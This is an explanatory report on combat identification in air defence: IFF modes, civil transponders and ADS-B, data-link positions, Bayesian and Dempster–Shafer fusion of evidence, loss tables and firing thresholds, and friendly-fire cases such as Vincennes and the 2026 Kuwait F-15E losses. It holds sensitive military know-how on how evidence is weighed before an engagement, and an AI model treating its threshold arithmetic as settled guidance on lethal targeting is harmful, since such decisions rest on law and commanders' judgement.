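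Mode 4 was the main way for US forces to identify friends in 2002, according to the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002). The Pentagon had asked the center, which writes procedures that the US services share, to plan for situations in which Mode 4 did not work normally. Its suggestions include changing the identification criteria and the rules of engagement, relying more on data links, redrawing the zones in which each weapon may fire, and putting more emphasis on "return to force" procedures, the agreed ways for aircraft coming home to show that they are friendly.

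The United States had hoped to replace Mode 4 much earlier, but in 1990 it cancelled the intended successor, the Mark XV, because the system was growing more complex and expensive. Forecasters had estimated that 17,000 or more sets would be needed, and the Office of Technology Assessment questioned the value of an IFF system too expensive to install on every aircraft and vehicle. If some of a force's aircraft lack transponders, a missing reply is weaker evidence that an aircraft is not friendly.

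Mode 5 replaced Mode 4 in US and NATO forces around 2020. It works on the same principle, with stronger encryption and a signal that is more resistant to interference. The reply can also identify the individual aircraft, and one version reports the aircraft's position, which makes it easier to match the reply to the right track. But an aircraft can't identify itself through Mode 5 if its transponder is broken or switched off, if its crew has loaded the wrong keys, or if it belongs to an ally that hasn't bought the equipment.

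### Civil transponders and position broadcasts

Civil aviation uses a version of the same system. By 1953, civil aviation had access to the frequencies and message formats of the Mark X, the forerunner of the Mark XII. Airlines adopted transponders faster after two airliners collided over New York in 1960. The military's Mode 3 is the same as civil Mode A. An air traffic controller gives each flight a four-digit code, the pilot enters it, and the code appears next to the track on the controller's screen. Some codes have fixed meanings, such as 7700 for an emergency.

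Flights far outnumber Mode A codes, so controllers reuse the codes, and a battery needs the controllers' current list to find out which flight is using a code. Pilots sometimes enter a wrong digit. Military aircraft also reply in Mode A when they fly through civil airspace, so a reply does not show that an aircraft is civil.

By the early 1990s, dozens of radars might interrogate an aircraft over Europe or the American coasts. Mode S, which most airliners now carry, reduces this congestion by giving each aircraft a permanent address, so that a radar can interrogate one aircraft without triggering replies from all the others. Many aircraft also use ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast). An aircraft with ADS-B works out its position from navigation satellites and broadcasts it with its address about twice a second, without waiting for an interrogation.

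An ADS-B broadcast contains no proof of who sent it, but a battery can compare the reported position, height and speed with its own radar track. If they agree, the broadcast is useful evidence that the track is the flight named in the broadcast. Interference with satellite navigation signals may cause an airliner to broadcast a position many kilometres from its real one. The battery's display would then show an aircraft that seems not to be broadcasting in one place and a broadcast position with no aircraft in another. Some light aircraft and gliders have neither a transponder nor ADS-B.

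### Positions sent over a data link

Military units also exchange tracks over encrypted radio networks called tactical data links. A friendly aircraft on the network reports its own position, and the battery checks whether one of its radar tracks is in the same place. A match is strong evidence that the track is a friendly aircraft, because only participants with the network's keys can send these reports. The reports can also reach a battery that has never interrogated the aircraft.

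Comparing an aircraft's reported position with its radar track fails if the aircraft's navigation has drifted or the battery's radar is out of alignment. The missile unit at Tehran had an alignment error of 105 degrees, so even if it had received such reports, every friendly aircraft's track would have been far from its reported position. Hills can also block the link that carries the reports, and some allies' aircraft have no terminal to send them.

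*Avoiding Fratricide*, an earlier chapter of the same 1993 study, cites a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire disappeared if the troops had either perfect IFF or perfect knowledge of where everyone was. According to the chapter, a force that knows the location of every friend can identify its enemies by elimination. This makes sense on a battlefield with only two sides, but an air-defence battery would count airliners as enemies unless it also knew the location of every civil flight.

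### Flight plans, corridors and points of origin

An airline files a flight plan before departure, giving the flight's call sign, aircraft type, route and expected times. Military planners set out a day's missions in an air tasking order. If a track appears where and when a flight is expected, it is probably that flight, although another aircraft could be in the same place. A flight that leaves late or detours around a storm may not match its plan, and the plan may never reach the people who need it. During the 1991 Gulf War, US Air Force and Navy planners struggled to send each other air tasking orders because some of their radios were incompatible and the orders were enormous.

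Procedural identification depends on corridors and height limits. In the usual arrangement at the time, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, commanders kept friendly aircraft out of strips of airspace defended by surface-to-air missiles, so crews could consider anything that entered them hostile. Friendly aircraft crossed the strips through undefended corridors. Commanders had to move these corridors often because an enemy could find them by watching the traffic, and after each move a pilot might still use the old route.

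In the Gulf War, friendly aircraft repeatedly broke such rules by entering areas that Army air defences were protecting. None were shot down by ground fire from their own side, but Patriot batteries had standing orders not to fire at aircraft. If the batteries had treated every aircraft that broke the rules as hostile, they would have had many friendly targets. Under those orders, however, Patriot contributed almost nothing to the defence against aircraft in that war.

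An aircraft's point of origin can be evidence that it is an enemy. A radar aircraft such as the American AWACS can sometimes follow a fighter from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield, which leaves little doubt about whose it is. But the radar may lose the fighter behind a mountain, or be unable to separate it from a friendly aircraft that comes close. When a distinct echo reappears, the radar data don't show whether it is the same fighter. A battery also rarely detects the take-off. In 1993 Patriot crews depended on higher headquarters for positive identification of enemies, and overloaded data networks could delay that information in a large battle. Civil aircraft may also take off from enemy airfields. The Iranian airliner that USS Vincennes shot down had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which fighters also used.

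Aircraft also reveal information unintentionally through their radar transmissions. Each type of radar transmits at characteristic frequencies and pulse rates, so a receiver on the ground may identify the radar an aircraft carries. That suggests the aircraft's type but not which side it is on, and a pilot can leave the radar off.

### Why a reply proves more than silence

Most of this evidence is much stronger when it is present than when it is missing.

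| Evidence | What its presence shows | What its absence leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF reply | Very probably a friend, if the reply is on the right track | A fault, wrong keys, a transponder switched off, an ally without the equipment, a civil aircraft or an enemy |
| Civil code or ADS-B broadcast | Probably the named flight, if radar and the controllers' list agree | A military aircraft of any side, a light aircraft or a fault |
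| Data-link position | Very probably a friend, if it matches the track | A friend without a terminal, a lost link or anyone else |
| Flight plan | An expected flight would be about here now | A delay, a diversion, a plan that never arrived or an aircraft with no plan |
| Corridor and height | The aircraft is behaving as a friend or airliner should | A navigation error, an out-of-date route, an emergency or an attack |
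| Take-off from an enemy airfield | An enemy aircraft, unless civil flights use the airfield | Almost anything, since radar seldom sees the take-off |

An enemy aircraft is very unlikely to produce a valid encrypted reply by accident, because it would need the right key and a working transponder. The main accidental error is attaching a reply to the wrong track. But a single problem can prevent the battery from receiving a friendly aircraft's reply. The transponder may fail, as the Tornado's did, the battery's interrogator may fail, or the aircraft's wing may block the signal during a turn.

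Friendly pilots sometimes switch off their transponders deliberately. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in the Vietnam War they switched off their Mark XII transponders as soon as they entered enemy airspace. Others described doing the same more recently near potentially hostile forces around the Mediterranean. They feared that the transponder's reply to an interrogation, even one from their own side, would reveal their position. A pilot who does this has to remember to switch the transponder back on before flying home towards friendly missiles.

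How much a failure to reply should count against an aircraft depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply and on who else is flying. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that when the United States controls the sky, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is likely to be friendly. Such an aircraft is less likely to be friendly over a front line where both sides have many aircraft and ground crews have just checked every friendly transponder. *Avoiding Fratricide* notes that rules of engagement settle in advance whether crews should treat an ambiguous target as friendly until proven hostile or hostile until proven friendly.

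### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E strike fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, but did not specify what kind of weapon hit the jets.

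Early accounts blamed surface-to-air missiles. By 3 March, unnamed people familiar with the case said that this was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which one US official said that an F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, and a second official said that this happened soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. CENTCOM's statement is compatible with this version, since fighters are part of a country's air defences.

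The visible evidence is consistent with a fighter having fired the missiles but doesn't prove it. In one video, an F-15E flies straight and level until a fairly small explosion hits it. The Aviationist notes that the F-15E has no sensor to warn its crew of a heat-seeking missile. A radar-guided missile would have set off an alarm, and the crew would probably have manoeuvred. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested shots from behind with a small heat-seeking missile. F/A-18s carry such missiles, but soldiers can also fire them from shoulder-held launchers.

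Nobody has publicly established what happened with IFF. The Aviationist suggests wrong codes or a malfunction, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it was unclear whether the American aircraft had their IFF on. If the Kuwaiti side interrogated all three aircraft and got no valid reply, a shared cause is more likely than three separate transponder failures on the same morning. Possible shared causes include wrong keys across the whole flight, a decision to fly with IFF off, and a fault in the Kuwaiti interrogator. It is also possible that nobody interrogated the aircraft, or that someone fired despite a valid reply.

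The former Air Force pilot said the normal sequence is to interrogate an aircraft and then, if there is no friendly reply, identify it visually. He added that an aircraft with its transponder off still has to show hostile intent before anyone engages it, and that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. Visual identification can fail, though. The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* recalls that in 1994 two US F-15 pilots over northern Iraq got no valid IFF reply from two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them by sight for Iraqi Mi-24 gunships and shot both down, killing 26 people.

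CENTCOM said the Kuwait incident was under investigation, but no findings appear to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, attributes the three losses to friendly fire on the basis of CENTCOM's March statement, but does not identify the shooter or the cause. The fighter account is more plausible, though it still depends on anonymous officials.

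It was the second known case in 15 months of friendly fire bringing down US fighters in the Middle East. The first was in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on its carrier. A US F-16 that went down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, on 4 December 2026 may be another case. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that people familiar with the initial review believed another American fighter had hit it, though CENTCOM was still investigating the cause.

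### The drone at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone struck Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three American troops and wounding dozens. The US government blamed Iran-backed groups. Nobody had tried to shoot the drone down. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reports a preliminary explanation that two unnamed US officials gave the next day. They said the attacking drone had flown in low while an American drone was returning to the base, and the defenders may have confused the two.

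This account is too early and too thinly sourced to settle the matter. A low-flying drone can also escape radar until it is very close, so the defenders may never have had a track to misidentify.

If the officials were right, the defenders correctly expected an American drone to return to the base but mistook another drone for it. The returning drone could account for only one radar track. If the radar was following both drones, a data-link position or an encrypted reply from the American one would have shown which track was friendly and left the other unidentified.

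## How the evidence is combined into one identity

By the time a crew has to label the silent aircraft, it may have an unanswered IFF interrogation, a guess at the aircraft's type, a few minutes of track history and a list of expected flights. These often conflict. The simplest way to resolve the conflict is a written rule. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, gives the example of a rule that lets a crew engage only if a visual sighting or the radar's classification indicates an enemy, and neither IFF nor the command network indicates a friend. Crews can memorise such a rule, but it stays the same whether half the aircraft in the sky are enemies or one in a thousand, and it doesn't account for how often each source is wrong. The main alternative is to give each piece of evidence a numerical weight and have a computer combine the weights.

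### Bayes' rule and the silent aircraft

NATO's standard method uses Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. It starts from how common each class of object is, then adjusts for how well each class would explain the evidence:

P(class | evidence) = P(evidence | class) × P(class) / (sum of the same product over all classes)

P(class) is the prior probability, the chance that the object belongs to a class before the computer considers the evidence. P(evidence | class) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing this evidence if the object belongs to that class. The result is the posterior probability. When more evidence arrives, the computer repeats the calculation with the posterior as the new prior. Peri (2001) explains this updating in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, an account of a US Navy research project.

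The example below applies the rule to the silent aircraft, using invented figures. The three classes are friend, civil and hostile (enemy warplanes and missiles).

| Evidence | Likelihood if friend, civil, hostile | Friend | Civil | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (the priors) | – | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| No IFF reply | 0.05, 1, 1 | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Missile-like approach | 0.10, 0.02, 0.80 | 20% | 7% | 72% |
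| In the return corridor, on schedule | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 82% | 2% | 16% |

The computer first accounts for the missing IFF reply. Friends fail to answer an encrypted interrogation 5% of the time, while civil and hostile aircraft never answer because they don't have the keys. The computer multiplies each prior by the likelihood of no reply, which gives 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for friend, 0.08 for civil and 0.02 for hostile. Dividing each by their total of 0.145 gives 31%, 55% and 14%, so the aircraft is now most likely civil. An enemy is twenty times as likely as a friend not to reply, but the aircraft is still more likely to be a friend than an enemy because friends were 45 times as common to begin with.

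The aircraft then descends fast and straight towards the battery, as a missile might. Few airliners do this, but some friendly aircraft and most attackers do. The probability that the aircraft is hostile rises to 72%. Finally, headquarters reports that a friendly aircraft is due in the return corridor at this time and height, and the track is where that aircraft should be. The probability that the aircraft is friendly rises to 82%, and the probability that it is hostile falls to 16%.

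The three pieces of evidence would give the same final result in any order, but the result depends on when the crew stops collecting them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had something like the first two, but its poor link to headquarters made the third harder to get.

### Where the numbers can mislead

If enemies are ten times rarer than the example assumes, the priors are 90% friend, 9.8% civil and 0.2% hostile. After the same missing IFF reply and missile-like approach, the aircraft is then 56% likely to be a friend, 24% civil and only 20% hostile, compared with 72% hostile under the original priors. During a large raid, the priors might instead be 60% friend, 8% civil and 32% hostile, and the missing IFF reply alone would make the aircraft 74% likely to be hostile. If nobody updates those priors after the raid ends, the computer will keep treating every aircraft with a broken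 transponder as probably hostile.

The example also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent within each class. Among friends, this means that an aircraft with a dead transponder is no more likely than any other to approach like a missile. That may well be false, because battle damage can both disable a transponder and make a pilot fly home by the shortest and steepest route. If 30% of silent friends approach this way, rather than 10%, the probability after the second step that the aircraft is hostile falls from 72% to 51%.

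Repeated evidence causes a similar error. A crew that gets no reply will normally interrogate again, but a broken transponder will fail to reply each time, so the second and third silences add almost no evidence. If the software treats the three silences as independent evidence, adding the missile-like approach brings the probability of an enemy to 91%. Ralston warns of a less obvious case, in which a battery adds information from a command network to its own result. That information may come from an earlier attempt to identify the same aircraft with a similar sensor, so the battery may be counting one observation twice.

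Ralston thinks obtaining the likelihoods is probably the hardest part of putting the method into practice, because a sensor's performance changes with distance, height and viewing angle, and nobody is likely to test every combination. He suggests that a panel of experts could estimate the missing figures for now. The 0.80 for a missile-like approach would then be the panel's opinion, even though the 72% calculated from it would look like a measurement on the screen.

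### NATO's standard, STANAG 4162

The NATO standardisation agreement STANAG 4162 sets out how to combine identification data in this way. According to Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, an account from the manufacturer Airbus, engineers have built the method into airborne reconnaissance systems and into air-defence systems on land and at sea.

The software first has to decide which track a piece of evidence belongs to. The source then makes a declaration, such as "reply" or "no reply". Two tables of probabilities turn this declaration into likelihoods. One describes the source itself, for example how often an interrogator misses a reply from a working transponder. The other connects what the source can detect with the classes that matter to the crew, for example what share of friendly aircraft have a working transponder. For a declaration D, a class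 B and the conditions O that the source can distinguish,

P(D | B) = sum over all O of P(D | O) × P(O | B)

Suppose 96% of friends have a working transponder with the right keys, the interrogator misses 1% of their replies, and the other 4% of friends never reply. The likelihood of silence from a friend is then 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 1, or about 0.05, the figure in the example. Keeping the tables separate is sensible because if an ally without transponders joins the operation, the 96% changes but the interrogator's miss rate does not.

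A common choice of classes is own, enemy and non-aligned, each divided into civil and military, so an enemy state's airliner doesn't fall into the same class as its bombers. The software multiplies the likelihoods from all the sources and applies the priors, which the standard calls the force mix ratio. It also checks for contradictions, such as two sources that strongly favour different classes, or a combined result that the priors make very unlikely, and can alert the operator. In the worked example, the missile-like approach and the return corridor would probably trigger such a warning, which is useful because the final 82% probability of a friend doesn't show that two pieces of evidence conflict.

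The calculation so far gives a set of probabilities, but the crew needs a single identity. To choose one, the software uses a loss table, which states how bad each label would be for each true class. The table below is an invented example that uses the probabilities after the missile-like approach.

| Label | Loss if friend | Loss if civil | Loss if hostile | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
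| Assumed friend | 0 | 20 | 100 | 74 |
| Suspect | 10 | 10 | 20 | 17 |
| Hostile | 100 | 100 | 0 | 28 |

The software calculates each label's expected loss by multiplying each loss in its row by the probability of that class and adding the results. "Suspect" has the lowest expected loss, so the software proposes it, even though the aircraft is 72% likely to be hostile. Bodenmüller explains that the software switches to a different loss table when the alert state changes or a track enters a self-defence zone. If the loss from labelling a real enemy "suspect" rises from 20 to 50, the expected loss for "suspect" becomes 39 and the software proposes "hostile" instead. Because the label can change this way without new evidence about the aircraft, an operator who sees it change needs to know whether the evidence or the loss table changed.

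The method also affects what units share with each other. Tactical data links normally pass on only the final identity, and Bodenmüller objects that the receiving unit then can't judge the evidence behind it. If one battery calls a track suspect because of a missing IFF reply, and a second battery adds its own missing reply, one dead transponder again counts twice. He prefers units to exchange the likelihoods from each source, which makes duplicates easier to spot, though the software still has to check for them. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), since replaced by a newer edition, has a chapter on how to combine sources that depend on each other.

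There is little public evidence of how well the method works. In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, Stroscher and Schneider describe an experimental version that they tried in a German air-defence control centre with simulated and live data. They report that imprecise priors caused no problem as long as the sources were well understood and contributed something to identification. This is plausible when several strong sources agree, because together they outweigh the prior, but it is much less reassuring when evidence is scarce, as it was in the rerun above. Stroscher and Schneider had also helped to develop the standard, and they give no error rates. Bodenmüller says that secrecy prevents him from publishing results, but that the identifications met operators' expectations. This is a weak test, since the operators may be wrong about how many enemies are present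 in the same way as the prior.

### How likely is likely enough to fire

A loss table with only two choices, fire or hold fire, gives a simple threshold. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, Cw the cost of a wrongful shot and Cm the cost of a missed attacker. If the crew fires, it does wrong only if the track isn't hostile, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × Cm. Firing has the lower expected cost when

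p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cw

which is the same as

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for firing is 50%, so the silent aircraft's 72% probability of being hostile is enough. The threshold rises to 90% if a wrongful shot is nine times as bad as a missed attacker, and the crew should then hold fire. A 72% probability justifies a shot only if a wrongful shot is less than about 2.6 times as bad. Counting the three silences as independent evidence would have raised the probability to 91%, enough to justify firing even if a wrongful shot were nine times as bad.

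Ralston derives the same kind of threshold in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is from an enemy than from anyone else. With only two choices, the crew should fire if this ratio exceeds

((1 − prior for hostile) / prior for hostile) × Cw / Cm

In the worked example, the silence and the approach together are about 129 times as likely if the object is an enemy as if it isn't. The prior odds are 49 to 1 against an enemy, so this ratio must exceed 49 for the system to call the object hostile if both kinds of error are equally bad, and 441 if a false hostile identification is nine times as bad as a missed enemy. The threshold depends only on the prior odds and how bad each error is, while the ratio depends only on the sensors, so a commander can reweigh the errors without changing the engineers' tables.

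To see how this would work in practice, Ralston made up figures for four sources: IFF, a radar that recognises aircraft types, a visual observer and a command network. Their answers can combine in 54 ways. He assumed that nine in ten aircraft were friends and that labelling a friend hostile was the worst error. With these assumptions, the evidence had to favour an enemy by 81 to 1 before the software would label an aircraft hostile. It gave that label to only 13% of enemies and 0.06% of friends. It labelled another 65% of enemies "unknown-assume enemy", which would not normally lead straight to an engagement.

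When he raised the share of friends to 99%, no combination of answers justified the hostile label. Even if all four sources give the strongest possible evidence of an enemy, the likelihood ratio is 270, while the threshold has risen to 891. Under these assumptions, the best rule is never to fire unless better or additional sources are available. At the setting where half of all enemies were labelled hostile, adding three more imperfect sources reduced the share of friends with that label from about 1% to 0.2%, but this depended on the new sources being independent of the old ones.

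The threshold formula does not account for the option of waiting. While the silent aircraft is still minutes away, the crew can call headquarters with little added risk, and in the example the answer lowers the probability that the aircraft is an enemy from 72% to 16%. Waiting is much more dangerous when impact is seconds away.

Passing the threshold also doesn't make a shot lawful. The probability concerns what the object is and whose it is, while the law of war and the ROE also depend on what it is doing and where. The commander judges how bad each kind of error would be, and the formula works with any figures. If a commander rates a missed attacker as nineteen times worse than a wrongful shot, the threshold falls to 5%. The silent aircraft then passes it as soon as it fails to answer IFF, when it is 14% likely to be hostile and 55% likely to be civil. Choosing a larger Cm doesn't change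 how much doubt the law permits about whether an aircraft is civilian.

### Dempster–Shafer and the two doctors

Bayes' rule is hard to apply to evidence that narrows an object's identity to several possibilities without favouring any of them. For example, a receiver may pick up a radar that an enemy's fighters and bombers both carry. According to Peri, the usual Bayesian treatment splits the weight of this evidence evenly between fighter and bomber, although nobody knows that they are equally likely. Dempster–Shafer theory lets the computer assign the weight to the pair as a whole.

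In this theory the weights are called masses, and they add up to 1. Suppose the receiver assigns a mass of 0.8 to "fighter or bomber" and the remaining 0.2 to "fighter, bomber or airliner", which amounts to not knowing. The belief in a class is the mass on that class alone, and its plausibility is the total mass consistent with it. For "fighter" the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 1. An operator can see from this wide gap how little is known, which wouldn't be clear from a single probability of 47%.

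To combine two sources, the computer multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other and puts the product on whatever the two sets have in common. Some pairs have nothing in common, for example if one source indicates an airliner and the other a fighter. Their products add up to the conflict, K. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what remains:

m(C) = (sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all A and B whose overlap is C) / (1 − K)

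Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, uses an example he credits to Zadeh to show how combining evidence can go wrong. Two doctors see a patient with headaches. One is 99% sure of a migraine and the other is 99% sure of allergies, and each gives a stroke 1%. A stroke is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other products, which total 0.9999, represent disagreement between the doctors. Dempster's rule discards them and divides the 0.0001 by the total that remains, which is also 0.0001. The result is certainty that the patient has had a stroke, which both doctors thought very unlikely. Bayesian multiplication gives the same answer. In air defence, one sensor might give an airliner 99% and another might give a fighter 99%, with each giving a cruise missile 1%. Combined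 in this way, their reports would identify the object as a cruise missile with certainty.

Philippe Smets's transferable belief model, published in 1990, keeps the conflict by assigning the 0.9999 to the empty set, which contains none of the listed diagnoses. It leaves 0.0001 on a stroke. Farrell interprets this as near-certainty that the patient has something neither doctor considered. He wants to allow for "none of the known types", as a radar classifier with a reject option does, because no list of aircraft and missiles is complete.

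This interpretation is too strong, because one of the doctors may be wrong. For a battery, a large conflict could mean an unfamiliar aircraft, a faulty sensor, or a report that the software has attached to the wrong track. The model detects the conflict but can't identify which of these caused it.

The absurd answer also depends on the first doctor ruling out allergies completely and the second doing the same for migraine. If both were right to do so and the list of diagnoses was complete, a stroke would be the only possibility left and 100% would be correct. If each doctor had instead given 98% to the favoured diagnosis and 1% to each of the others, Bayesian multiplication would have given migraine and allergies just under 50% each and a stroke about 0.5%. Engineers can avoid most such results by making sure the software never treats an outcome as impossible.

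Farrell turns masses into probabilities with a formula by Smets that divides by one minus the mass on the empty set. In the doctors' case, this means dividing 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the probability of a stroke is again 100%. The model's warning is therefore useful only if the software checks the mass on the empty set before it calculates a probability, and shows that mass to the operator.

### Choosing a method

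Bayes' rule fits best with decisions about firing, because its probabilities can be used directly to weigh the consequences of firing or holding fire, and anyone can inspect the priors. But it requires figures that the user may not have. A Bayesian system can include an "other" class for unfamiliar objects, but someone then has to estimate how common those objects are and what evidence they would produce. The conflict checks in NATO's method are another remedy, since they would also have flagged the two doctors' disagreement.

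Dempster–Shafer theory is better at showing ignorance and at using sources that recognise only broad groups, but it handles strong disagreement between sources poorly, which is when a crew most needs help. *Fusion of Identification Information from ESM Sensors and Radars Using Dezert–Smarandache Theory* (Pietkiewicz, 2023) tests rules that redistribute the conflict among the competing answers instead of discarding it. In the example of the two doctors, the simplest of these rules would give about 49.5% each to migraine and allergies and 1% to a stroke. This is more sensible, but it leaves no room for an unknown illness. The paper also has sensors assign mass directly to identities such as "suspect" and "unknown", which seems a mistake because these describe the state of the evidence rather than kinds of aircraft. NATO's method avoids this by choosing the label only at the end.

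Tests have not shown either the Bayesian or the Dempster–Shafer method to be clearly better. Peri reports a simulation with four imaginary targets in which the classifiers sometimes had a correct description of the targets' signals and sometimes a wrong one. After five measurements, the Bayesian classifier was correct 70% of the time on average and the Dempster–Shafer classifier 58%, but the Bayesian results varied more from case to case. When the researchers changed how they assigned the masses, the two did equally well with a correct description, and Dempster–Shafer did slightly better with a wrong one. How engineers set up a method seems to matter at least as much as the theory behind it.

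The transferable belief model offers the best way to handle unfamiliar objects but has the least public evidence behind it. Farrell supports it with worked calculations, not trials on real tracks. For a decision to fire, the Bayesian method with conflict checks seems safer, provided that a conflict warning stops the system from acting on the probability until someone has investigated.

### When two tracks cross

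All these methods depend on evidence being attached to the right track. If an airliner and an enemy fighter cross paths and the computer attaches each aircraft's echoes to the other's track, the airliner takes on the hostile label, and every later calculation starts from the wrong identity.

Farrell describes two older ways of handling identities when two tracks cross. Some software marks both tracks unknown, which loses the information that one of them is probably an enemy. Other software leaves both labels unchanged, so if it can't tell which aircraft is which after the crossing, there is an even chance that it has swapped them. The crew's display would show two definite identities and no warning that they might be swapped.

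His own method records the doubt. Suppose that before the crossing one track was 90% likely to be an airliner and 10% an enemy fighter, and the other the reverse. Afterwards, each track could be continuing either history. The software therefore combines the two sets of masses with a rule for "one or the other", which multiplies them as before but puts each product on everything that either source allowed. Both tracks receive the same result:

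| Mass on | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Enemy fighter | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Airliner or enemy fighter | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.82 |

Dividing the 0.82 equally gives 50% for each type on each track. The software retains which two types are involved, so less information is lost than if it marked both tracks unknown. Farrell would have it report the broader category that covers both. Here that category is "aircraft", which is accurate but of little use to a crew that has to tell an airliner from an attacker. A display that linked the two tracks and marked their identities as possibly swapped would help more. A label assigned before the crossing should not be enough to keep either track eligible for automatic engagement.

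New evidence can restore a track's identity after a possible swap. If a clear sensor observation of the second track then favours an enemy fighter by 90% to 10%, the probability that the track is a fighter returns to 90%. Farrell adds that software can then infer the other track's identity, because if one of the pair is civil, the other must be the adversary. This inference is certain only if the original identities and the new observation were certain. With the figures above and an even chance of a swap, the first track is 76% likely to be the airliner, not 90%. A battery that treated the inference as certain could fire at an aircraft that no sensor had observed since the crossing.

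An image of an aircraft may take several minutes to reach the battery, and the aircraft's track may have crossed another in the meantime. Farrell's software records when tracks were too close to tell apart. It attaches the image to the track as it was when the sensor took the image, then works forward through any crossings since. An image of an enemy fighter from before a crossing therefore counts as evidence about both tracks.

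## What human operators add to the radar's picture

In the worked example, the probability that the silent aircraft was hostile fell from 72% to 16% because headquarters knew that a friendly aircraft was due in the return corridor, which no radar could have measured. Operators combine knowledge like this with the display to gain situational awareness, an understanding of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. They can lose it by failing to notice a track, misreading what it is doing, or failing to foresee where it will be in a minute.

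### The information that sensors don't hold

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives an unusually full account of what a crew knew before it fired. It contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry into how USS Vincennes came to shoot down the Iranian airliner, and his superiors' comments on that inquiry.

Ships joining the US force in the Persian Gulf received a briefing on arrival and regular messages afterwards. In June 1988 the force's commander warned Vincennes that Iranian F-4 fighters at Bandar Abbas had changed their flying pattern, and later that F-14 fighters had moved there. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, had just won a victory on land and was bombing Iranian oil facilities and ships, so the commander expected Iran to retaliate against shipping. Intelligence reports pointed to some kind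 of unusual attack over the 4 July weekend. The crew also knew that F-4s had taken off from Bandar Abbas on 18 April, during a battle between American and Iranian ships in the same waters.

The crew had much less information about airliners. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, on routes that covered at least half of its navigable waters. But the force did not send its ships a list of airline flights until 28 June, five days before the shooting. The ships' only source for the IFF codes that airliners used was notes passed on by other ships.

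| Information | How it reaches the operator | How it can change an identity |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence warnings | Briefings and messages, sometimes days old | An unknown becomes suspect because commanders expect an attack |
| Friendly missions | Air tasking orders, planning meetings, radio calls | An unknown in the right place at the right time becomes an assumed friend |
| Civil traffic | Airline schedules, air traffic controllers, notes from other units | A match with a flight supports neutral, but a late flight may not match |
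| Recent attacks | Experience and reports from other units | An aircraft on a similar route to an earlier attacker becomes suspect |
| Equipment faults | Technicians, fault reports, the previous watch | A missing IFF reply counts for less, so the track may stay unknown |
| Political circumstances | Orders and commanders' assessments | An approach that would look routine in a quiet month looks threatening in a crisis |

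In terms of Bayes' rule, most of this information changes the prior, whereas a known fault changes how much weight a piece of evidence should get. A flight schedule or a report of a returning mission concerns one aircraft at one time, so it is more specific than a warning about a holiday weekend, which applies equally to every aircraft in the region, including airliners.

Experience can also mislead operators about how likely an aircraft is to be civil. In the month before the shooting, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. This record could lead a sailor to underestimate the chance that a suspicious aircraft was an airliner, because crews had chosen to challenge aircraft that already looked military, while thousands of airliners flew past unchallenged. To judge an aircraft taking off from Bandar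 Abbas, the crew needed to know what share of departures from that airport were civil. Ten airline flights were due to leave there on 3 July alone.

### How naval crews judge a threat

The US Navy funded research on how crews make these decisions in response to the loss of the airliner and an attack the year before, in which the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to recognise an Iraqi aircraft as a threat. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* summarises interviews and experiments with Navy personnel. On average, the participants had spent three and a half years working in air defence at sea, in the combat information centres of Aegis ships, where crews run the radars and weapons.

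The researchers identified 18 cues, but participants usually looked at only 6 to 13 of them for any one aircraft. Each cue received a weight based on how often participants used it and how early. The six with the most weight, in order, were

1. the aircraft's origin
2. its IFF mode
3. intelligence reports
4. its altitude
5. how close it was to an airway
6. its radar emissions.

Intelligence reports ranked above speed, course, distance, manoeuvres and whether the aircraft carried weapons. Of the things the radar could measure about the aircraft's flight, only where it came from did not rank below intelligence reports.

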